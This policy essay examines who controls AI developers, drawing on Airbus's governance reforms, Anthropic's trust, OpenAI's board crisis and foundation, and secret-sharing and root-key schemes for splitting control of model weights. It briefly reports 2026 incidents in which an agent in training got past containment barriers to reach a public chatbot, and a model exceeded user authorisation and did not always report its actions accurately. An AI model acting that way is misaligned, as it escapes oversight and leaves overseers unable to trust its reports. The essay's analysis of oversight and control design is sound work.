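| Major acquisitions | Both sides, and the French state can veto | Both sides | The board, with no veto for any group |

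A board committee now proposes all 12 directors, at least eight of them independent. Enders said that no shareholder could "directly or indirectly appoint board members", according to The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012).

France and Germany kept some influence over directors through "national defence companies" that hold sensitive military assets. Each government has the right to consent to three outside directors of its own national defence company, two of whom must also sit on the parent's board. If the two companies share none of these directors, up to four of the parent's 12 directors need a government's approval to serve on a defence company's board. Neither government can remove them from the parent's board, but a nominating committee has a reason to choose people whom the relevant government will accept.

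The three states also promised to vote together against changes to certain governance rules if any one of them asked. By mid-2026 France and Germany each held about 10.8% and Spain just over 4%, according to *Airbus un empire politiquement intouchable*, a critical account from the Université populaire de Toulouse, an adult-education group. If changing the rules takes two thirds of the votes cast, as it did in 2001, their combined stake of nearly 26% can block a change when three quarters of the shares vote. No single state has a veto at the shareholders' meeting, but each can call on the others to help protect the 2013 settlement. No confirmed report shows that these rights have changed since.

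### Did less state power make Airbus more successful?

Airbus's recent results look like strong evidence for the reform. Airbus (2026) reports that it delivered 793 airliners in 2025 and made an adjusted operating profit of €7.1 billion. In 2006 it delivered 434, and EADS's operating profit was €0.4 billion.

But 2006 was the year of the A380 crisis. In 2005, under the same pact, EADS had made €2.8 billion. Most of Airbus's rise came before the reform, with its share of worldwide airliner deliveries growing from 15% in 1990 to 52% in 2006. From 2006 to 2025 its deliveries grew by about 3% a year, which is unremarkable given that air traffic was growing by nearly 5% a year in the mid-2000s.

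Boeing's troubles are another possible explanation, and they also make it a poor comparison for isolating the effect of Airbus's reform. McMillan (2024) describes product delays, certification problems and internal dysfunction at Boeing in *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline*. Exchange rates matter too, because Airbus sells in dollars but pays many of its costs in euros. Le Grand and Ries estimated that a ten-cent fall in the dollar cost Airbus €1.2 billion in revenue. Airbus also had to reorganise after the A380 failure, a process that Dörfler and Baumann (2014) study in *Learning from a Drastic Failure*.

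The reform's effect on appointments is clearer, although it came slowly. The first chairman after 2013 was French and the chief executive German. Their successors reversed the nationalities, so the Franco-German balance survived without a rule requiring it. In April 2026, Airbus announced that Amparo Moraleda, who is Spanish, would become chair in October (Airbus, 2026). Under the founding pact, one chairman came from the French side and the other from the German side.

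The end of the A380 is weaker evidence of managers' independence. Enders decided to end production of the prestigious European airliner, but only after Emirates had abandoned a large order that would have saved it. Aviation Week's *Analyzing The Airbus A380's Premature End* attributes the aircraft's failure to managers who misread the market, which can happen without political interference.

### Who would control an "Airbus for AI"

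Several recent proposals present Airbus as a model for countries that cannot match American or Chinese AI developers on their own. Public AI, a group that promotes publicly accessible AI, proposes a "Public AI Company" in its policy brief *Airbus for AI*. The group's summary, *An Airbus for AI* (2025), addresses Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, among others. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan call for an international laboratory with public and private partners.

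Airbus has had very different rules at different times, so comparing a state-owned AI developer to it does not settle whose consent the developer would need. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites both Airbus and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as precedents. CERN is governed by a council in which each member state has one vote, whereas governments have had no veto over ordinary Airbus board decisions since 2013. Founders who agreed to follow both examples could still disagree about whether a government may stop a training run.

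The 2000 pact would be hard to extend to many countries. Two equal sides can each have a veto and still reach decisions, at least when both want to sell aircraft. If six countries each named two of 12 directors, and major decisions needed nine votes, any two countries could block a release. They could also each demand a data centre in return for their votes, much as Airbus's partners divided its factories.

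Airbus's 2013 rules would protect an AI developer's managers from such bargaining, but would give member states no right to stop the release of a model or its weights. States can do without a similar right at Airbus partly because aviation regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. An AI company with a similarly independent board would need an outside body with comparable powers, or a short list of decisions that require the states' consent.

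The national defence companies would also be harder to copy in AI. A missile business has its own factories and staff, so a government can protect it without controlling the production of airliners, but a military AI model may be an adapted version of the civilian one. France could approve the directors of a subsidiary that adapts a copy of the weights for the army, but the parent company would still decide how to train the next model. To have a say in that, France would need a consent right over training at the parent, the kind of power the 2013 reform removed.

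## Independent trustees at Anthropic and OpenAI

Airbus's governments gave up most of their power to a largely independent board. Two American AI developers have instead given a body separate from the board the right to choose directors. Anthropic's is a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company, and OpenAI's is the nonprofit foundation that the company grew out of. State-owned funds have invested in both companies, including Singapore's GIC in Anthropic and Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI, but no government chooses the members of either body. The two bodies are the closest existing examples of independent trustees with legal power over a leading AI company.

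### One share and five trustees

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect directors. Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, these steps depended on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised. The trust chose its first director, software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later.

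Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Its stock-market filing describes a board of seven. The trust now has a single Class T share, which the five trustees vote as a unit, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. They cannot sell the share, and it pays them nothing however well the company does.

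| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who else must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| Three | The other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes | Nobody |
| One | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee |

Anthropic counts the seventh director as one of the trust's, so it can say the trust elects a majority. But the trust needs the nominating committee's agreement to appoint or remove that director, and the founders will probably control the committee. In practice, the trust picks three directors, the founders pick three, and they have to agree on the last one.

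If they cannot agree and the seat is empty, a motion to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, fails with three votes out of six, assuming each side's directors vote together. A tie could also stop a model's release, but only if releases needed the board's approval, and press accounts of the filing mention no such rule. Deadlock therefore favours the managers. They also benefit if the seventh director sides with them after being appointed, because the trust then needs the committee's consent to replace that director.

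Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's formal power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee that can refuse the trust's nominee. Amodei is a founder of the company and the chief executive's sister.

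Anthropic's founders vote through Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that issuing more ordinary shares would not reduce that percentage. Founder LLC has seven members and decides by majority, so any four can direct its vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Those four can therefore choose three of Anthropic's directors, and public investors cannot outvote them. Each founder also has roughly 240 million ordinary shares, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These shares give the founders additional votes and a large financial interest, though they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

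This balance will shift once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks this will happen well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust will have the least power during the years when its supervision matters most.

Even a trust with a secure majority would have only indirect power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It has to work through the directors it elects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press (in an article carried by Boston 25 News) that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

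### Who the trustees are and what they know

Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The consultation lets managers influence the choice without casting a vote that anyone could examine. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Other members have included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who cannot judge a model's dangers themselves need someone to explain them, and the people best placed to explain them work for the company.

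The original trustees had one-year terms, which make it easy for a bloc to take over. If the trustees decide by majority, three of them can decline to renew the other two, bring in two allies and hold all five seats within a year. But trustees who choose their own successors can fill a vacancy without waiting for a President and a Senate to agree, which the Federal Election Commission cannot do. Even so, two of the original five had left by April 2024, and the first new trustee did not join until June 2025.

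The Class T stock entitled the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. This is much less than a right to read safety tests or see which customers get which model. The trust also advises the board and management on reducing AI's risks, so its members probably learn more than they are entitled to. But managers can stop sharing the extra information, and would be most tempted to do so during a dispute.

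### Who can overrule the trust

Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic presented the stockholders' power as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but did not publish the required percentages.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the stock-market filing, argues that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without knowing what percentage of stockholder votes was needed to abolish it. Suppose the founders and two large investors held 80% of the votes. If the threshold were 75%, they could abolish the trust whenever they agreed to, but if it were 90%, they would also need the holders of half the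 remaining votes.

The filing disclosed who elects whom, which answered part of this complaint, but it may have confirmed the rest. thezvi reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. According to thezvi, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This could give more weight to employees who care about the company's mission, but people who work for Anthropic would still be able to overrule the trust that is supposed to check it.

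There is a reasonable argument for some kind of override, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody. If a bloc took over the trust, a supermajority of stockholders might be the only remedy. Anthropic says in its filing that its provisions for losing the Class T share are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even without that share, directors would have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. The filing also says that the trustees have "sufficient independence" to ensure that the company balances profit against its mission. Before the listing, Anthropic cited quiet-period rules when it declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

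The public benefit purpose is a weak substitute for trustees. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the public. Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors and refused. They may therefore put safety before profit but seldom have to, especially when the company decides how to measure the public benefit.

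### Five days at OpenAI

So far only OpenAI has had an open confrontation between such a body and a chief executive. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and had no duty to increase investors' profits, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this without anyone else's consent.

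The directors could not make Altman's dismissal last. They gave the public few details, named one interim chief executive and replaced her with another two days later. Microsoft, the main investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them owned equity in the company, which investors had valued at more than $80 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

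A higher voting threshold would have made the board even weaker. Altman and his ally Greg Brockman had two of the six seats, so a rule requiring five votes would have given them a veto over Altman's dismissal. The directors' main problem was that they did not control OpenAI's staff or computing power, and an AI company is worth little without them.

It is still unclear whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the company seriously failed to inform its board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI may have escaped proper supervision, or its staff and investors may have corrected the board's mistake.

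Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen there. He had a point, since the trust elects directors and does not dismiss executives itself. This makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it also makes it harder to act quickly when a chief executive deserves to be dismissed.

Anthropic has also reduced its large investors' formal influence. According to thezvi, Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes. But Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. Both companies could therefore pressure Anthropic's directors in a crisis without casting a vote, much as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

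### The foundation's new powers

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation and its nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors owning the rest. Special rights let the foundation appoint and remove the company's directors regardless of how many shares it holds.

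OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both states supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change. Among other conditions, the attorneys general required directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

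The committee has a more direct power than Anthropic's trust, because it can stop a release without replacing anyone. Its weakness is that the foundation's board and the company's board began with almost the same members. If the company's directors approved a dangerous release, most of the people who could dismiss them would be those same directors. The conditions required at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to be people who did not sit on the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. On a foundation board of eight, two such directors could object, but the other six could outvote them.

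### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped important work twice in September 2026, and the committee might have been expected to play a part both times. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round the barriers meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better safeguards.

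On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had gone beyond what users authorised and had not always reported its actions accurately. Explaining the decision to journalists, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

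None of these accounts mentions the foundation or its committee. That is weak evidence that they stayed out of the decision, since a committee can work privately, and managers may be more careful when they know it could overrule them. The accounts do show managers stopping a release on safety grounds, apparently without needing to be forced. The committee's veto would face a harder test if Jain's team wanted to stop a release and Altman did not.

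The timing of the first incident is more useful to drafters. Two and a half hours is a long time for an agent to be loose, but too short to convene part-time trustees. Staff should therefore be able to stop a run immediately, but need the trustees' consent to restart it. If the trustees deadlocked, the run would stay stopped.

The White House accord that several AI companies signed at the end of September relies on similar internal controls. It calls for a board committee and an outside auditor, which could give directors information that does not come from management. But the accord is voluntary, and a committee whose members were chosen by the chief executive's allies would add little. An auditor can report that a company has broken its own rules but cannot make it stop.

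Anthropic's main promise about pauses comes from its chief executive, Amodei, who said on the day of the listing that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. However, thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unless its rivals do. Under its disclosed powers, the trust could enforce Amodei's promise only by changing the board.

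### What a public developer could copy

Two companies and one open confrontation are thin evidence for any design, and they show more about how trustees can fail than about which rules would prevent capture. A government should also not expect to gain this protection by taking a stake in a company that has it. Under Sanders's stock tax, Anthropic would presumably have to create a second Class T share, giving the trust and the state's commission one vote each. Neither could elect a director without the other, so the sitting directors would stay until the trust and the commission agreed.

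Trustees of a state-owned developer should not depend on the government of the day for their seats. The OpenAI crisis offers some support for this, because the outside directors who voted against Altman did not depend on him for their living. Anthropic's method of letting trustees choose their successors would exclude both ministers and voters from the choice. Drafters could divide the nominations among courts, universities and opposition parties, within the limits that US court rulings place on federal bodies. Having several appointers helps only if they are independent of one another, as the trustees were assumed to be in the seven-trustee calculation.

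Staggered terms would slow down a government that controlled appointments. If one seat falls vacant each year, a government that lasts four years can fill four seats, which is a majority on a board of five or seven but not on a board of nine. Four seats would also be too few to control a board of seven that needs five votes to act. A government that won re-election could fill enough seats to control either the board of nine or the board that needs five votes. Neither company has tested staggered terms against such a government. Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms, but only after most of the founders have left, and the plan does not cover the trustees.

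There is somewhat better evidence for a guaranteed right to information. Toner's account suggests that a board can have full legal authority and still not know about the most important release in its company's history. Giving outsiders access can also produce findings that a company might not choose to publicise. The Los Angeles Times reports that Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A state-owned developer's statutes could give trustees the same test results as the chief executive, on the same day, and let them question staff without a manager present.

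Trustees would also need staff to read those results, and a budget that neither the company nor a minister could cut. The published descriptions of Anthropic's trust do not mention any staff of its own, and events at OpenAI do not show what difference such staff would have made. The best evidence that trustees need their own staff comes from Intelsat, whose members often voted on plans prepared by the American company that managed the satellites. Five trustees with other jobs would probably depend on management at least as much.

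Someone outside the company should be able to ask a court to enforce the trustees' powers. Under Anthropic's trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. Delaware law also lets sufficiently large shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for ignoring its purpose, but gives no such right to members of the public whom the company harms. The attorneys general overseeing OpenAI represent the public, and they obtained real concessions while OpenAI still needed them not to object. No one has yet tested in court whether they can enforce those conditions against a company that resists. A state-owned developer could give each trustee the right to sue, so that a majority that had given in could not stop the others from going to court.

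The rule for replacing trustees has to work when people are behaving badly. The gap at Anthropic's trust shows that even trustees who choose their own successors need a deadline. Each trustee could name a reserve, whom the other appointers would approve in advance. If a trustee resigned or a minister dismissed one, the reserve would take the seat the next day. This would remove most of the benefit of emptying seats to cause a deadlock. It would also work even if the remaining trustees could not agree.

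OpenAI's directors also needed a plan for the week after they dismissed the chief executive. Trustees who might do the same could agree beforehand on an interim replacement the staff would accept, and prepare an explanation to publish the same day. A state could avoid giving employees large holdings whose value depends on one leader, although it might then struggle to recruit them. Its contracts for computing power could also prohibit suppliers from withdrawing service because the chief executive had changed. These measures would not protect trustees from the government, which, unlike Microsoft, could change the law.

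## Splitting technical control of model weights and data centres

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they did not control the company's staff or computers. A joint AI developer could have a similar gap between legal and physical control. Its members might vote against releasing a model, but the country hosting the data centre could run it anyway. Engineers can narrow this gap by building the consent requirement into the machines, so that anyone who ignores the vote also has to break through a technical safeguard.

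### Sharing a secret

The basic tool is secret sharing, which divides a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it and fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. If they used padlocks, every possible group of five would need a lock that none of its members could open. Eleven people can form 462 such groups, so the cabinet would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

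Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of padlocks. In the simplest case, the polynomial is a straight line, which can be determined from any two of its points but not from one alone. To share a secret so that any two of three people can recover it, a dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each person a different point on the line.

The method uses remainders after division by a prime number instead of ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the prime is 11 and the secret is 7. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, so the line is *q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*.

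| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13, remainder 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16, remainder 5 | 5 |

Holders 1 and 2 can find the slope by subtracting the first share from the second. This gives 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 because −8 + 11 = 3. They can then subtract the slope from the first share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

Holder 1, acting alone, knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10. The secret could be 4 with a slope of 6, or 9 with a slope of 1. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely however much computing power holder 1 has.

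Higher thresholds need curves with more random coefficients. A six-of-nine scheme uses a polynomial of degree five, which takes at least six points to determine. Real schemes use much larger numbers so that nobody can guess the secret.

The dealer can later draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out new shares. A thief who has three old shares and three new ones still cannot recover the secret, because the six points do not lie on one curve. The secret is vulnerable when the dealer creates it and when the holders reassemble it, because all of it is then in one place. Shamir suggests a device that assembles a temporary copy, uses it and destroys it.

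### Six founders to decrypt, one to stop

In the international project that MacAskill describes for Forethought, the nine founding members would hold parts of the encrypted model weights. Six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, "if technically feasible". The easiest approach would be to split the short key needed to decrypt the weights. If the weights themselves were split using Shamir's secret sharing, each of the nine shares could be as large as the model, because a share can be as long as the secret.

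If any four founders withheld or lost their shares, the other five could not recover the decryption key. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, and recommended choosing *k* and *n* so that only a sufficiently large minority can block action.

A six-of-nine key does not quite match the project's voting rules. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so no major decision could pass without it, but six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights against its wishes. Shamir's method can correct this by giving some holders more shares than others. If the US had four shares and the other eight founders had one each, a threshold of nine out of 12 would require the US and five others. But the US could then make the weights unrecoverable by destroying its shares.

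Withholding a share also doesn't stop a model that is already running, because the machines have already decrypted its weights. MacAskill would therefore give the leaders of every founding member access to shutdown switches in the project's data centres. Any one leader could then stop a data centre, although decrypting the weights would still require six consents.

This asymmetry helps the smaller members most. Suppose the US government seized the project's American data centres after the project had built AGI. The other founders could not outvote the US on ordinary decisions, and forming a coalition would take time, but any one of them could use the switches to act within minutes.

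One member could abuse its switch. A government might threaten to shut down a model that hospitals depend on unless it got its way in a trade dispute. Hackers could also look for the least secure of the nine switches. The design protects the weights much better than the service. If each switch had an independent 2% chance of misuse in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 17%. If each share of the key had the same 2% chance of falling into the wrong hands, the chance of losing six would be less than one in 100 million.

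MacAskill suspects that the US would refuse to accept the switches. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* offers a milder variant in its footnotes, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Founders would be less tempted to threaten this in unrelated disputes, because they would lose expensive chips by doing it. But if the US owned half the chips, it could keep using them after everyone else had destroyed theirs.

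A short pause that expires unless more members extend it, like the one suggested earlier for training runs, would limit blackmail. But a government that had seized a data centre could wait for the pause to end.

### The internet's root key

Control of the key that secures the internet's domain name system has been split since 2010. The system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged an answer. The chain of signatures begins with this single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps copies of it in tamper-resistant devices in California and Virginia. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

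IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the thresholds. Each site has seven "crypto officers" from outside organisations. Another seven outsiders hold shares of a recovery key that protects the backups.

| Action | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Using the root key | Three of the site's seven crypto officers |
| Rebuilding the recovery key from its shares | Five of the seven recovery share holders |
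| Entering the room with the safes | Two designated people together |
| Holding an emergency ceremony | Staff, with no outside officer in the room |

The 21 outsiders come from 17 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, and only three are American. People affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, cannot serve. The operator invites more than three officers to each ceremony in case flights are delayed (IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*). It also checks the recovery shares every year by asking each holder to photograph their share with a secret phrase.

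The officers normally meet four times a year. Each meeting lasts three or four hours and produces three months of signatures. ICANN streams these ceremonies, and pages such as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) provide recordings and audit footage. These records make it harder to use the key secretly and let outsiders check that staff followed the script. An AI developer could publish a similar record each time its members decrypted a model, leaving out military details.

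On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in California, staff found a fault in one of the safes. IANA postponed the ceremony and said that the Virginia site was available if needed (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock. On 15 February, Kim Davies, the head of PTI, announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start around midnight, about three days late (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020). Internet users noticed nothing because earlier ceremonies had produced enough signatures to cover the gap. A data centre that needed fresh consent after every restart would have no such reserve unless its members approved some restarts in advance.

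Two months later, the pandemic tested the system more severely, because most crypto officers could not travel. In ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), the board warned that computers would start rejecting website addresses in July if nobody held a ceremony. The board authorised a series of fallbacks, including a ceremony with no outside officers present, which PTI had designed its facilities to allow in an emergency.

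The fallback was possible because the officers' smart cards stay in deposit boxes at the site, and the officers carry only the keys to the boxes (RIPE NCC, 2020). PTI planned to obtain three officers' keys or drill their boxes open. Sergey Myasoedov (2020), a reader of a mailing list for network operators, objected that using the cards without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the system. Four officers handed over their credentials voluntarily, so no drilling was needed (Kühne, 2020). Seven people held the ceremony on 23 April and made nine months of signatures so that no further ceremony would be needed that year.

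PTI's decision was reasonable, and it acted in public. But the episode shows that three-of-seven consent protects the key from a few dishonest employees much better than from the organisation that owns the safes. A government that controlled the site could declare an emergency of its own. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option on a US government website in 2008, would have addressed this by splitting the root key among separate operators. MacAskill's design is similar, because the shares would be in nine countries.

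### Weights in use

Three officers activate the root key for a few hours each quarter, but a model's weights have to be readable by the chips for as long as the model is in service. Once six founders have agreed to decrypt the weights, people with enough control over the machines may be able to copy them, and the founders' shares offer no protection against a copy.

The operator can also replace the root key. It began using a new one on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. A thief would then have little use for the old key, but nobody can revoke stolen model weights in this way.

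Splitting the key is also pointless if someone already has an unencrypted copy of the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that training a large model involves many teams, which gives many people access to the weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A joint project would have to apply this rule from the first day of training, well before the founders vote on a release.

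Weights can already be encrypted in storage. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that keeps them unreadable until an authorised user loads them. A joint project could split the key to such a file among its members. *LoREnc* (2026) restores the protected weights only during the calculation, using keys from a secure environment, but it was tested mainly on image generators.

A more ambitious approach, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) applies it to language models and allows for encrypting the weights as well as the questions, in which case the machine's owner would never see the weights. But this takes far more computation than running a model unencrypted, and nobody is publicly known to run a leading model this way.

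Secure enclaves are closer to practical use. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot normally read. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial in which Anthropic put a model into an enclave and the UK's AI Safety Institute added a confidential set of biology questions. Neither side could see the other's material, and each could approve or refuse every computation. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

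This is the nearest existing equivalent to a consent right over the use of a model, though it involved two cooperative parties and one short test. The organisers had yet to scale the method up to the largest models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware custody of weights could one day support agreements between countries, but ranks protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

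### Whoever holds the building

Shutdown switches depend on wires, software and guards located in some country's territory. A host government that planned to seize a data centre would try to disconnect the foreign switches first. Engineers could design the chips to stop unless they regularly receive permission from the members, so that cutting the connection would stop the machines. The root system already works somewhat like this, because its signatures expire after at most 21 days. A host with physical possession and enough time might still modify the chips, or use them to train a new model without the original weights.

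MacAskill would put half of the computing power in the US and the rest in other founding countries. Each government could then stop part of the project by cutting the electricity to its own sites. The other countries could not stop the American half this way, although that is the half their ability to cut power is supposed to control.

Protecting the weights from theft may also require help from the government that the split is meant to restrain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government assistance. If American agencies guarded the project's main data centre, they would keep out foreign spies but would also be best placed to take the weights themselves. Inspectors from the other founders could watch the guards but could not stop them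 from seizing the weights.

Technical controls still change how a government would have to cheat. While the weights are encrypted, it would need to win over five other founders or steal their key shares. To take over a running data centre, it would have to act before eight governments could use their switches, and they would probably notice. The controls are weakest against quiet copying or misuse of a running model, which may take only a few insiders.

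A vote to decrypt also does not limit what people ask the model a month later. Six founders might approve a model for medical research, and the host's security service might then use it to track journalists. The rules for the root key avoid this problem by allowing the key to sign only one kind of record. An AI model has many uses, so the members would have to approve the whole system it runs in, including its standing instructions, its list of users and the logs that inspectors can read. An enclave could withhold the decryption key from any machine whose software differs from the approved version. That would stop an official from secretly removing a safeguard, but it would not stop an authorised user from asking an approved model for something the founders never considered.
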